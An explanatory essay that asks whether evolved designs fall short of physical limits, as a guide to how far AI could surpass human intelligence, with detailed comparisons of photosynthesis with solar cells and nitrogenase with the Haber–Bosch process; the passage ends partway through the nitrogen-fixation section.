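# What the gap between evolved and engineered designs says about how far AI could exceed human intelligence

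## The argument and how performance is compared

Evolution and engineering have produced solutions to many of the same problems. Leaves and solar cells both capture sunlight. Some bacteria make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and so do factories. Birds and aircraft fly, eyes and cameras detect light, and brains and computers process information. In a fair number of these cases, people have measured how well both the biological and the engineered versions perform, so we can tell which is better and by how much.

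How engineered designs compare with evolved ones depends on what is measured. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), give the example of flight in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aircraft carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest birds. But no aircraft grows from an egg or regrows a damaged wing surface in flight.

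Comparisons like this bear on AI because the human brain also evolved. If other products of evolution perform far below the best that physics allows, the brain may too, which would leave room for artificial minds much more capable than human ones.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced the human brain.
2. In other fields, evolution's products fall well short of what is physically possible.
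3. The brain is probably no exception.
4. So AI could go far beyond human cognition.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second is an empirical claim that needs support from measurements in many fields. It is also vaguer than it seems, because what is possible for an aircraft differs from what is possible for an animal that has to hatch, feed and breed.

The argument relies mostly on premise 3, which generalises from a sample of cases to the brain, where the answer is still unsettled. The strength of this premise depends on how many cases there are, how closely they resemble the brain, and whether the people who collected them favoured cases in which machines do better. The cases also concern speed, load, sensitivity or energy use, whereas the conclusion concerns thinking. A brain could be slow and wasteful as hardware and still use a method of thinking that is hard to improve on.

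The conclusion gives no date and does not guarantee that anyone will find the better design. What counts as "far beyond" human intelligence is partly a matter of choice. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined superintelligence as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, use a more practical standard in *From AGI to ASI*. They describe a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology.

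Both works argue that AI can pass the human level on grounds that don't depend on a comparison with leaves or birds. Chalmers thought it unlikely, on the face of it, that human processing is anywhere near the physical limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that people can copy a program together with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, enlarge its working memory and pool the experience of many copies. They conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count collectives of AI systems. So there could be plenty of room above the human level even if the argument from evolved designs failed.

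That argument can add evidence where Chalmers relied mainly on a presumption. Chalmers considered the objection that humans sit at a limit point in the space of possible minds. On one version, no system could be more intelligent than a human. On another, more intelligent systems are possible, but no easy path leads to them from systems like us. A long record of evolved designs far below their physical limits would count against the first version. It would count much less against the second, because better designs can be possible without being easy to reach.

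### Gap and headroom

Two ratios help to keep the discussion straight. The **gap** is engineered performance divided by evolved performance on a stated measure; above 1, the machine is better. **Headroom** is the best physically possible performance divided by evolved performance on the same measure. Where a low figure is the good one, as with cost, "performance" means the inverse, so that higher is always better. With M for the machine's performance, E for the organism's and L for the physical limit:

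gap = M ÷ E

headroom = L ÷ E

Nothing outperforms the physical limit, so M cannot exceed L, and the gap cannot exceed the headroom. If a machine does a hundred times better than an organism, the headroom is at least 100.

If the machine instead does a hundred times worse, the gap is 0.01, which shows only that the headroom is at least 0.01. But we already knew the headroom was at least 1, because the organism's own performance is possible. Engineers may simply not have matched the organism yet, and the organism could be exactly at the limit or a million times below it. A win for the machine is therefore much more informative than a loss, because only a win can raise the minimum we infer for the headroom.

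Data storage illustrates the point. In a 1959 lecture, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated how small a space could hold all the books in the world. He allowed 100 atoms for each bit, which he knew was a safe estimate because DNA uses about 50. The computers of the time were nowhere near either figure, so their performance was no guide to the limit. Today the storage element of a memory card, about the size of a grain of sand, holds some ten million times as much as the largest vacuum-tube computers of the 1950s, though it is still less compact than DNA. The gap between engineered storage and DNA has narrowed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the gap between DNA and the physical limit has not changed.

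A machine that outperforms an organism usually has less to do. *Cognition spaces* (2026), a paper on natural and artificial forms of cognition, stresses that organisms consist of many nested, redundant parts which they must keep replacing while remaining the same individual, and that existing artificial systems come nowhere near this. An aircraft that flies faster than a bird proves that faster flight is possible, but not that a bird could have flown that fast while still growing from an egg, repairing its own tissue and raising chicks. The physical limit may be much higher for a machine free of those demands than for an organism that has to meet them.

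This is a serious problem for the claim that evolution did a bad job. It matters less for the question of how capable AI could be, because AI is free of most of the same demands. For example, technicians replace a failed chip, and a factory makes the next one. The looser limit is therefore the relevant one for AI, provided that AI really can do without whatever the organism had to provide.

A comparison can sometimes use a calculated design instead of a working machine. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 1998 study in which Robert Freitas, an author on medical nanotechnology, designed an artificial red blood cell. It is a pressure vessel of diamond or corundum (crystalline aluminium oxide), one micron across. He estimated that it would tolerate 100,000 atmospheres. Filled to only 1,000, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the tissues as the same volume of natural red cells. Freitas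 also kept some of the constraints that aircraft designers drop, because his cell has to work in the bloodstream and run on the glucose there. Nobody has built one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the exact design may well not work, and argue that some other design could still beat the natural cell by a factor of hundreds. That is reasonable, but an unbuilt design is weaker evidence of room for improvement than a working machine.

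The laws of physics set upper bounds on performance. The Landauer limit, for example, is the least energy that a device must release as heat when it erases one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. It limits how energy-efficient anything that computes by erasing bits could become, but it doesn't show that any real device can get close. No comparable figure exists for intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical upper bound, an idealised agent called AIXI that does best on average across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones, but no computer could run it exactly. They also list physical and logical limits on any superintelligence, and observe that it is not easy to work out from these which concrete things it could or could not do.

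### Peak performance, running efficiency and build cost

Gap and headroom only have meaning relative to a chosen measure, and a different measure can reverse the result. There are three broad kinds of measure. Peak performance is the most a design can do, regardless of the resources it uses. Running efficiency is useful output per unit of energy spent while operating. Build cost is the energy or money needed to make the device or organ.

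A crane and a human arm show the difference. The figures are round numbers chosen for illustration. The crane weighs 10,000 kilograms and can lift its own weight. Its hook and cable weigh 200 kilograms, and its motor converts 70% of the energy it uses into lifting. The arm weighs 3 kilograms, can lift 20, and converts 20% of its food energy into lifting. Both must lift their own moving parts along with the load. Weight is a rough proxy for what it takes to build each one.

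| Measure | Crane | Arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance: heaviest load | 10,000 kg | 20 kg | 500 |
| Running efficiency at full load | 69% | 17% | 4 |
| Running efficiency with a 1 kg load | 0.35% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Build cost: load lifted per kg of device | 1 kg | 6.7 kg | 0.15 |

The crane is 500 times better than the arm on peak load but almost seven times worse on build cost. Which one runs more efficiently depends on the job, because a crane lifting a bag of sugar spends nearly all its energy raising its own hook. The claim that cranes are better than arms is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies what they are better at.

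Comparisons of brains and chips have the same problem. A modern AI processor such as NVIDIA's H100 draws hundreds of watts and the human brain about 20, which makes the brain look far more efficient. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired computing, argues that this ignores how much work each does per second. A fair comparison has to divide the energy by the amount of work, and that requires a task that both can do. For a long time there were few such tasks, but there are many more now that AI systems can also hold conversations and write code.

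Of the three measures, peak performance is arguably the most direct guide to how far AI could go. A brain can use only what fits in a skull and what a digestive system can supply, whereas a company can give an AI system a building full of chips and a power station to run them. Running efficiency and build cost still matter, because they determine how much machine thinking a given budget buys. But an AI could use a thousand times as much energy as a brain and still be far more capable.

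### Matching the brain and exceeding it

People have compared evolved and engineered designs both to forecast when AI will match the brain and to estimate how far beyond the brain it could then go. The argument above concerns only how far AI could go, but much of the literature is about when it will match the brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument by comparing AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flying was possible before people managed it, and he argued that existing brains should likewise give us confidence that we can build intelligent machines. Chalmers stated the argument more formally. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

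Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, raised an objection to this forecast. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, every civilisation that asks the question will find that evolution produced its own ancestors. The fact that humans evolved therefore may not tell us how hard intelligence is to produce. They concluded that other evolutionary evidence, together with disputed ways of reasoning from one's own existence, can wholly or partly answer the objection. The objection applies only to the forecast, because how lucky evolution was to find the human brain is a separate matter from how much better a brain could be.

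Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for the foundation Open Philanthropy quantified the first use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra first estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) per second. An AI might need fewer if engineers do better than blind chance, or more if biology is still ahead of technology. Cotra looked at how designed systems compare with evolved ones in other fields, and at how existing AI systems compare with animals of similar computing capacity. She settled on an estimate that human-level AI would need ten times as many operations as the brain, or 10¹⁶ per second.

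In a forecast like this, if engineers typically trail evolution by a factor of ten, the estimate of the computation needed rises tenfold and the predicted date moves back. But a machine's failure to match an evolved design doesn't show how far AI could exceed human intelligence. A forecaster also has good reason to average over wins and losses, since the aim is to find the typical state of engineering at a given time. That average is a poor guide to the limit, because cases where engineers have so far failed cancel out cases where they have shown that more is possible.

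The most systematic plan for collecting such data comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate problems, from hovering, jumping and piercing to adhesiveness, toxicity and liver function. For each, the group planned to find the best evolved and engineered solutions and ask five questions:

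- How long do engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, then to match, double and triple it?
- What does their progress look like around the point where they first match it?
- How efficient, per unit of energy or mass, are the first machines to match it?
- How long do engineers then need to find a more efficient solution?
- How similar is the first equally good machine to the evolved design?

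AI Impacts hoped that regularities across these problems would carry over to intelligence. It had no results when it described the project, but it later published individual cases, including the energy efficiency of two of the Wright brothers' aircraft. The project's questions mostly concern the period around when engineers match evolution. None covers how far the evolved solution is from the physical limit, so even complete answers would reveal more about timing than about how much improvement is possible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who assisted Cotra, has made a smaller survey of artificial organs, solar panels, processors and cameras, which also measures how far engineers have got.

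Yudkowsky and Soares are the clearest case of the second use. They treat biology as a lower bound on what technology can do, and attribute its distance from the limits to the way natural selection searches for designs. The size of that distance matters a good deal if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI. Ord (2026) models this feedback loop in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and expects a conceptual or practical limit to eventually stop the growth. Even a short burst of explosive growth could cover a very large range of capabilities if that limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, but growth would soon stop if the limit is just above the human level.

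## Capturing sunlight: leaves and solar cells

Researchers have traced where the energy in sunlight goes in both leaves and solar cells, so good figures exist for the efficiency of each and for the physical limit. One recent solar cell turns 35.5% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, while most crops store 1% or less over a year. This comparison unfairly favours the solar cell, because a plant also has to store the energy and build itself.

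### Where the energy goes in a leaf

Most crops are either C3 or C4 plants. C3 plants, such as rice and soybeans, first turn carbon dioxide (CO₂) into a compound with three carbon atoms, while C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, first turn it into one with four. *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield* (Zhu, Long and Ort, 2010) follows 100 units of sunlight through both types and calculates the smallest losses possible with plants' current biochemistry, assuming a leaf at 30 °C and the CO₂ level of 2009.

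| Energy left after each loss | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100 | 100 |
| Light outside the usable range | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Reflection and transmission | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Surplus energy of bluer light | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Thermodynamic limit on useful work | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Making carbohydrate | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Leaves can use roughly the visible wavelengths of sunlight, which carry less than half of its energy. They reflect or let through about a tenth of this usable light, much of it green. A blue photon (a single particle of light) carries up to 75% more energy than a red one, but chlorophyll sheds the surplus as heat, so both photons do the same work. Thermodynamics limits that work to 63% of a red photon's energy.

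A C3 plant needs at least eight red photons to turn one molecule of CO₂ into carbohydrate, which stores about 55% of their usable energy. Photorespiration then uses up about half of that stored energy. It happens because rubisco, the enzyme that attaches CO₂ to a sugar, also reacts with oxygen, and the plant has to spend energy recycling the by-product. C4 plants largely avoid this loss by concentrating CO₂ around their rubisco, but this raises the minimum to twelve photons. Both types use at least 30% of the remaining energy to grow and maintain their cells.

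An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008), gives the same maxima of 4.6% and 6%. It adds that the C4 advantage will disappear as CO₂ nears 700 parts per million, compared with 380 at the time.

Real crops do much worse. *Photosynthetic energy conversion efficiency* (Slattery and Ort, 2015) pooled 164 studies of crops growing under relatively little stress. As a share of all sunlight, average efficiency was 1.4–1.7% for C3 legumes such as soybeans, 1.8–2.0% for other C3 crops and 2.2–2.4% for C4 food crops. That is 30–45% of the theoretical maximum. A few plants come closer. Zhu and colleagues cite an Amazonian grass and the biofuel grass *Miscanthus*, which both stored about 3.8%.

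Much of the shortfall occurs in bright light. In dim light, a healthy leaf works close to its theoretical maximum. At half of full sunlight, it may use only 25% of the photons it absorbs, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that it uses less than 10% in full sunlight. The leaf's chemistry can't keep up, so the leaf turns the excess energy into heat to avoid damage.

### Where the energy goes in a solar cell

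The light-absorbing layer of a solar cell is a semiconductor with a threshold energy, called its band gap. Photons with less energy than this produce no current, and each photon with more frees one electron, with the surplus energy becoming heat. A low band gap therefore wastes much of the energy in blue light, while a high one wastes red and infrared light.

William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser worked out the best compromise in 1961. The efficiency limit for a cell with one absorbing layer under ordinary sunlight is now put at 33.7%, with a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts, according to *Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films* (2024). In *Singlet Fission Photovoltaics*, Baldacchino, Collins and colleagues (2022) explain that more than 50% of the energy in sunlight is lost because of the mismatch between the band gap and the range of colours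 in sunlight. More than 10% is lost because the cell receives light from one small part of the sky but emits it over a much wider angle, which increases entropy. The other unavoidable losses, from the light the cell emits and the heat it must pass to its surroundings, total at most 5%.

These figures rest on assumptions that engineers can get around. *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed* (Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues, 2019) lists five, including a single sharp threshold and exactly one freed electron per absorbed photon. A tandem cell stacks two absorbing layers with different thresholds. The upper layer absorbs the bluer light, and the lower layer absorbs the redder light that passes through. This reduces the largest loss and raises the limit to 44.6%.

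The record efficiency for one such design, which has a layer of perovskite (a family of light-absorbing crystals) on top of silicon, is 35.5%. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi presented the result, certified by the European Solar Test Installation, in July 2026, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026). *Celle solari tandem perovskite silicio* (Torcolacci, 2026) still listed it as the record in October. The record for this design was 33.9% in late 2023, and its theoretical limit is about 43%.

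Large panels are less efficient than small laboratory cells. The best large tandem panel converts 29.4% of the energy in sunlight to electricity, and the best large silicon panel converts 26.4% (pv magazine, *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance*, 2026). A commercial silicon panel that LONGi launched in June 2026 reaches 25.2% (PV Tech, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*, 2026).

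Plants also have two light-absorbing systems in series, but they gain much less from the arrangement because both systems respond to nearly the same colours and so compete for the same photons. The review *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship et al., 2011) estimates that this overlap cuts efficiency nearly in half compared with using two well-chosen thresholds.

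### Comparing electricity with biomass

The efficiency of a solar cell is the electrical power it delivers in strong sunlight divided by the power of that light, and doesn't account for storage. The efficiency of a crop is based on the energy left in its biomass at the end of a season or a year, after the plant has used some to stay alive. Electricity can also run a motor straight away, while biomass keeps for months and may be edible.

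Blankenship and colleagues made photosynthesis and solar panels more comparable by having the panel make a fuel too. In their calculation, the panel's electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, which takes 1.23 electronvolts. Photosynthesis needs almost the same energy, 1.24 electronvolts, to make carbohydrate from CO₂ and water.

The estimate starts with a typical silicon panel of the time, which converted 18% of strong sunlight into electricity. Changes in the sun's angle reduce the yearly average to about 95% of that, and commercial equipment for splitting water was up to 80% efficient. Multiplying the three figures gives about 14%. A mismatch between the panels' voltage and the voltage the equipment needs could bring this down to 10–11%.

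The table compares plants with that 10–14% and with the 13–19% that the same formula gives for the 25.2% panel of 2026. The gap is the panel's fuel efficiency divided by the plant's.

| Plant or alga | Energy stored | Gap, 2011 panel | Gap, 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, whole year | 1% at most | at least 10–14 | at least 13–19 |
| Microalgae, whole year | 3% | 3–5 | 4–6 |
| C3 crops, rapid growth | 3.5% | 3–4 | 4–5 |
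| C4 crops, rapid growth | 4.3% | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Microalgae, rapid growth | 5–7% | 1.4–3 | 2–4 |

Blankenship and colleagues concluded that plants at their short-term best come within a factor of 2 or 3 of the solar panel. That comparison uses the plants' best weeks but the panel's yearly average. Over a full year, the panel outperforms plants by at least a factor of ten, mainly because a field captures nothing for much of the year.

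Hydrogen is also a much simpler product than biomass. As Blankenship and colleagues point out, no solar device can produce the range of complex organic compounds that plants do, or copy itself. Turning hydrogen into sugar or starch would use additional energy, so the gap for making food must be smaller than the one in the table.

### The cost of building a collector

Plants take far less time than solar panels to capture as much energy as went into making them. Christiano compared the two on this measure, using for plants the doubling time of the fastest-growing water plants, about half a day. A plant that has doubled in size has captured enough energy to build another plant like itself.

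For panels, he converted money into energy. Large solar farms cost about $1 per watt of capacity when he wrote, and a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours at $0.05 each. A one-watt panel needs 20,000 hours of full sunlight to generate that much, or 4,000 days at five hours a day. Plants therefore did better by a factor of 8,000, or about four orders of magnitude.

Solar power has become cheaper since then. Large solar farms now cost very roughly $0.70 per watt as a world average, and the panels alone perhaps $0.10. But price is a poor measure of energy use, because it also covers wages, land and profit. Christiano thought his method might overstate evolution's advantage by up to about an order of magnitude. Based on a direct count of energy use, current silicon systems take around a year to generate the energy needed to make and install them.

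| How to count the cost of the panel | Payback time | Plant's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 per watt, whole solar farm | 4,000 days | 8,000 |
| $0.70 per watt, whole solar farm | 2,800 days | 5,600 |
| $0.10 per watt, panel alone | 400 days | 800 |
| Energy actually used | about 365 days | 730 |

Three orders of magnitude is therefore a better estimate than four. The choice of plant matters less. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, takes a little over a day to double at its fastest, and some single-celled algae take only a few hours, so half a day is a reasonable middle figure. None of them can grow that fast for long outside ideal conditions, since a pond soon fills up. A solar panel lasts about 25 years, so one that generates as much energy in a year as was used to make it will generate about 25 times that amount over its lifetime.

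Two of Christiano's other solar figures need correcting. He assumed that a 40-pound (18-kilogram) rooftop panel covers about 10 square metres, which made it some 50 times as heavy as the same area of rice leaf. But sixty cells measuring 156 millimetres on each side cover only about 1.5 square metres, so the panel weighs about 12 kilograms per square metre, or 250 to 600 times as much as the leaf. Such leaf weights normally exclude water, and a living leaf weighs several times more, so the true ratio is probably closer to 100.

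He also estimated that panels take six orders of magnitude more energy to make than leaves of the same area. He used 40 grams for ten square metres of leaf, though his own figure of 20 to 50 grams per square metre implies 200 to 500 grams. He then applied the energy content of fresh spinach, which is mostly water, to what is probably a dry weight. Correcting both errors raises the energy in the leaves from 0.01 kilowatt-hours to between 1 and 2.4, and reduces the difference to a little over four orders of magnitude at his price of $1 per watt. If panels instead take one year to generate the energy used to make them, the difference is about three orders of magnitude, in line with the table.

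The correction also removes an oddity that Christiano noticed. By his figures, a plant should capture the energy used to build its leaves in about a minute, over a hundred times faster than any plant grows. By the corrected figures, a leaf with 4.6% efficiency needs two to five hours of full sunlight.

### How much room there is above the leaf

Solar panels beat plants on running efficiency by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the plant and the period measured. This supports the premise that evolved designs fall short of what is possible, but it could never have supported it strongly, because efficiency cannot exceed 100%. A machine can outdo a plant that stores 4% of sunlight by at most a factor of 25. Speed and carrying capacity have no such nearby limit, which is one reason aircraft can beat birds by much more.

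The headroom also depends on which parts of the plant we treat as fixed. The maxima of 4.6% and 6% are for plants with today's biochemistry, including rubisco and the plant's own respiration. Blankenship and colleagues give a limit of about 12% for any process that makes sugar with chlorophyll and the two existing light-absorbing systems. A device that splits water using a single light-absorbing material could reach about 24%, and one with two well-matched materials could approach 40%. The limits of 6%, 12%, 24% and 40% are about 1.4, 3, 6 and 9 times the 4.3% that a C4 crop stores during rapid growth.

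The gap is larger by another measure. According to *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems*, photosynthesis draws CO₂ from the air at an average of 1/25 to 1/70 of the maximum possible rate. That average covers the whole globe and the whole year, so the gap reflects deserts and winters as well as the shortcomings of leaves.

### Attempts to improve photosynthesis

Unlike solar panels, modified plants can show whether a plant could do better while still growing, repairing itself and setting seed.

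Rubisco is an obvious target for improvement. It works slowly, so plants make a lot of it, which helps make it the most abundant protein in the biosphere. It also reacts too often with oxygen instead of CO₂. *Photosynthetic Efficiency Improvement* (Slattery and Ort, 2021) says this is likely because the enzyme evolved when the air held plenty of CO₂ and little or no oxygen.

More selective versions of rubisco tend to be slower, which suggests a trade-off between selectivity and speed. A common explanation is that CO₂ and oxygen are both small molecules with few features to tell them apart, so the enzyme favours CO₂ by binding tightly to the half-finished product of the CO₂ reaction. This tight binding also slows the release of the finished product.

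If this is right, natural rubisco may be close to the best enzyme of its kind, even though C3 plants lose about half of their remaining energy to photorespiration. As of 2021, every attempt to redesign it had failed, although researchers had its detailed atomic structure. Like any failure to beat an evolved design, these failures are only weak evidence of a limit.

Other projects leave rubisco unchanged and reduce the damage from its reaction with oxygen. One approach inserts genes from the bacterium *Escherichia coli* into the chloroplasts of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories. The genes provide a shorter way to recycle the by-product of that reaction. By 2010, according to Zhu and colleagues, a bypass of this kind had made model species more productive. This is good evidence that there is room for improvement within biology, because the plants still had to do everything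 else a plant does. It is weaker evidence about crops in a field, or about wild plants that face drought and competitors.

A larger project aims to turn rice into a C4 plant. C4 photosynthesis has evolved many times in separate lineages, but the change involves the anatomy of the leaf as well as several enzymes. Replacing the whole carbon-fixing cycle would be more radical still. Most of the natural alternatives fail in the presence of oxygen, though Blankenship and colleagues mention one in certain bacteria that doesn't. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*, a review from January 2026, lists bypasses and entirely artificial cycles among current strategies, but still puts the measured efficiency of crops at 1–3%.

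Zhu and colleagues describe a field experiment in Illinois that tested how much soybeans would benefit from better carbon fixation, without altering the plants. Researchers raised the CO₂ around the crop from 380 to 550 parts per million. Photosynthesis in the leaves rose by 23% and the seed harvest by 15%, so the rest of the plant could evidently handle a good deal more carbon than it normally receives.

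Some of the waste in bright light may be useful to the plant. Upper leaves absorb far more light than they can process, while the leaves below get too little. This lowers the output of the field, but it also shades competitors, which can help an individual plant reproduce. Farmers gain nothing from this competition, since all the plants in the field are theirs. Researchers are therefore trying to reduce the light-absorbing pigment in algae and crops so that more light reaches the lower layers.

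Other losses seem to protect the plant. Some researchers have proposed altering ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main energy carrier, so that it stores more energy from the same light. Using experiments and computer models, Davis and Kramer found in *The Limits of Photosynthetic Efficiency* (2020) that making one energy-storing step more efficient would probably cause other steps to produce damaging forms of oxygen. An engineer who considered only that step's efficiency would overestimate the room for improvement.

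Conventional breeding has so far raised crops' conversion efficiency only slightly. Slattery and Ort found genetic gains of less than 0.7% a year, where they found any. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the engineering changes they review could together more than double the potential yield of the major crops.

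## Making ammonia: nitrogenase and the Haber–Bosch process

Living things need nitrogen to make proteins and DNA. Air is 78% nitrogen, but very few organisms can use it in that form. Some bacteria and other microbes turn it into ammonia (NH₃) with an enzyme called nitrogenase, at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Factories make ammonia with the Haber–Bosch process, which passes nitrogen and hydrogen over hot iron at more than 100 times atmospheric pressure. Although nitrogenase works under milder conditions, it uses over twice as much energy per molecule of ammonia as a good factory.

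### Two ways to break the bond

A nitrogen molecule (N₂) is two atoms joined by a triple bond, one of the strongest in chemistry. Breaking it completely takes about 945 kilojoules (kJ) per mole (6 × 10²³ molecules). The molecule is also symmetrical, so it has no positive or negative end to attract other chemicals.

Turning nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia nevertheless releases energy overall, about 92 kJ per mole of nitrogen:

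N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Nitrogen and hydrogen can sit mixed at room temperature for years without reacting, because adding the first two hydrogen atoms to a nitrogen molecule takes roughly 200 kJ per mole. Only the later additions give that energy back.

In the Haber–Bosch process, nitrogen sticks to an iron surface, which splits it into separate atoms. Hydrogen atoms then attach to each nitrogen atom one at a time. *Bio-Inspired Photocatalytic Nitrogen Fixation*, a 2025 review, gives typical conditions of 400–500 °C and 150–300 bar (one bar is about atmospheric pressure). The iron splits nitrogen fast enough only at high temperature. But the reaction gives off heat, so a high temperature also favours the reverse reaction, which breaks ammonia down. High pressure counteracts this because the forward reaction turns four molecules of gas into two. Only some of the gas reacts on each pass, so the plant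 condenses out the ammonia and recycles the rest.

Nitrogenase weakens the bond in stages instead of splitting it at the start. Its overall reaction is usually written as:

N₂ + 8H⁺ + 8e⁻ + 16 ATP → 2NH₃ + H₂ + 16 ADP + 16 Pᵢ

Here e⁻ is an electron, and ATP is the cell's main energy carrier, which releases energy when it splits into ADP and phosphate (Pᵢ). Threatt and Rees (2022), in *Biological nitrogen fixation in theory, practice, and reality*, describe how two proteins carry out the reaction. The smaller one picks up an electron, docks with the larger one, transfers the electron, splits two ATP molecules and detaches. This happens eight times. The electrons collect on a cluster of metal atoms in the larger protein, and nitrogen binds there only after three or four have arrived. When nitrogen binds, the cluster releases a molecule of hydrogen, which carries away two of the eight electrons.

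Much of the rest is uncertain. *A Proposed Complete‐Cycle Mechanism for Conversion of N2 to NH3 by Mo‐Nitrogenase*, published in July 2026, still treats how the enzyme can work at room temperature as an open question after five decades of research.

### Energy per mole of ammonia

The International Energy Agency's *Ammonia Technology Roadmap* (2021) puts the energy use of the best gas-fed plants at 28 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia, after subtracting the energy in the surplus steam they can export. That is 28 kJ per gram, or about 477 kJ per mole (17.03 grams).

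Nearly all of this energy is in the natural gas that provides the hydrogen. Combining the hydrogen with nitrogen at high temperature and pressure takes little more, because the reaction generates most of the heat it needs.

Nitrogenase uses both electrons and ATP, which a cell can obtain by breaking down sugar. Großkopf and LaRoche (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Costs of Dinitrogen Fixation in Crocosphaera watsonii WH8501*, convert both into the same unit. One molecule of glucose can supply 24 electrons or, if the cell burns it for energy, 30–36 ATP. Half of the nitrogenase equation gives the cost of one ammonia molecule:

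- Electrons: 4 ÷ 24 = 0.167 glucose
- ATP: 8 ÷ 36 to 8 ÷ 30 = 0.222–0.267 glucose
- Total: 0.389–0.433 glucose

Burning a mole of glucose releases 2,805 kJ, so nitrogenase uses about 1,090–1,220 kJ per mole of ammonia, or 2.3–2.6 times as much as a Haber–Bosch plant.

The enzyme's figure would fall by about a tenth if it counted the electrons that some microbes recover from lost hydrogen, and by about another tenth if it left out the heat released when water vapour from burning fuel condenses, as the industrial figures do. But Harris, Dean and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Kinetic Model of Nitrogenase Catalysis*, found that the two proteins often go through their cycle without usefully transferring an electron. They put the real minimum at about 25 ATP per nitrogen molecule instead of 16, which raises the total to 1,440–1,640 kJ.

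| Route | Energy per mole of ammonia | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum, from natural gas | 317 kJ | 1 |
| Best gas-fed plant | 477 kJ | 1.5 |
| Average plant, 2020 | 698 kJ | 2.2 |
| Nitrogenase, 16 ATP | 1,090–1,220 kJ | 3.4–3.8 |
| Nitrogenase, 25 ATP | 1,440–1,640 kJ | 4.5–5.2 |
| Legume, including its root nodules | 1,600–3,800 kJ | 5–12 |

The minimum of 317 kJ per mole comes from the IEA's figure of 18.6 gigajoules per tonne, and is essentially the energy that burning the ammonia would release. Starting from glucose gives a similar minimum of about 350 kJ, because each ammonia molecule needs three electrons, which an eighth of a glucose molecule can supply. The enzyme therefore uses 3 to 5 times the minimum energy, while the best Haber–Bosch plants use only 1.5 times the minimum.

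Some published comparisons favour the enzyme. *Catalyst screening for electrochemical ammonia synthesis*, a review from April 2026, concludes that nitrogenase is much more efficient than Haber–Bosch, giving 244 kJ per mole for the enzyme and 520 for the industrial process. The enzyme's figure is exactly the energy released by splitting eight ATP molecules under standard conditions, at 30.5 kJ each. It omits the energy supplied by the electrons, which is another 470 kJ, and the energy lost in making ATP from food, whereas the Haber–Bosch figure is large enough to include the energy in the gas that supplies the hydrogen.

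The electrons alone take about as much energy as the whole industrial process. ATP accounts for the remaining 620–750 kJ, or more if the revised count is right. This energy seems to be needed to move electrons quickly and in the right direction without high temperatures, and it doesn't end up in the ammonia. Biochemists have rebuilt a version of the enzyme thought to be between 540 million and 2.3 billion years old, and found that it needs as much ATP per electron as the modern one. Evolution has therefore not reduced the ATP requirement since then, either because no enzyme that uses less ATP can work at these temperatures or because small mutations don't lead to one.

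### The cost of keeping oxygen out

The energy figure for the Haber–Bosch plant covers purifying the gases as well as making the ammonia, so it is fairer to compare the plant with a whole organism than with the enzyme alone. Organisms also use energy to protect nitrogenase from oxygen, which permanently disables it.

Großkopf and LaRoche measured this energy use in *Crocosphaera watsonii*, a single-celled ocean bacterium that photosynthesises by day and fixes nitrogen at night. They grew it under ordinary air and under gas with only 5% oxygen. The cells multiplied equally fast, but those in ordinary air used 9.3 molecules of oxygen for each nitrogen atom they fixed, compared with 3.2 in low oxygen. At about 470 kJ of energy from sugar per mole of oxygen, that is roughly 4,300 kJ and 1,500 kJ per mole of nitrogen atoms, including the cells' normal upkeep. Großkopf and LaRoche attribute about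 60% of the respiration in ordinary air to removing oxygen or repairing the damage it causes. They inferred this from the respiration left after subtracting other known uses, so it could include something else.

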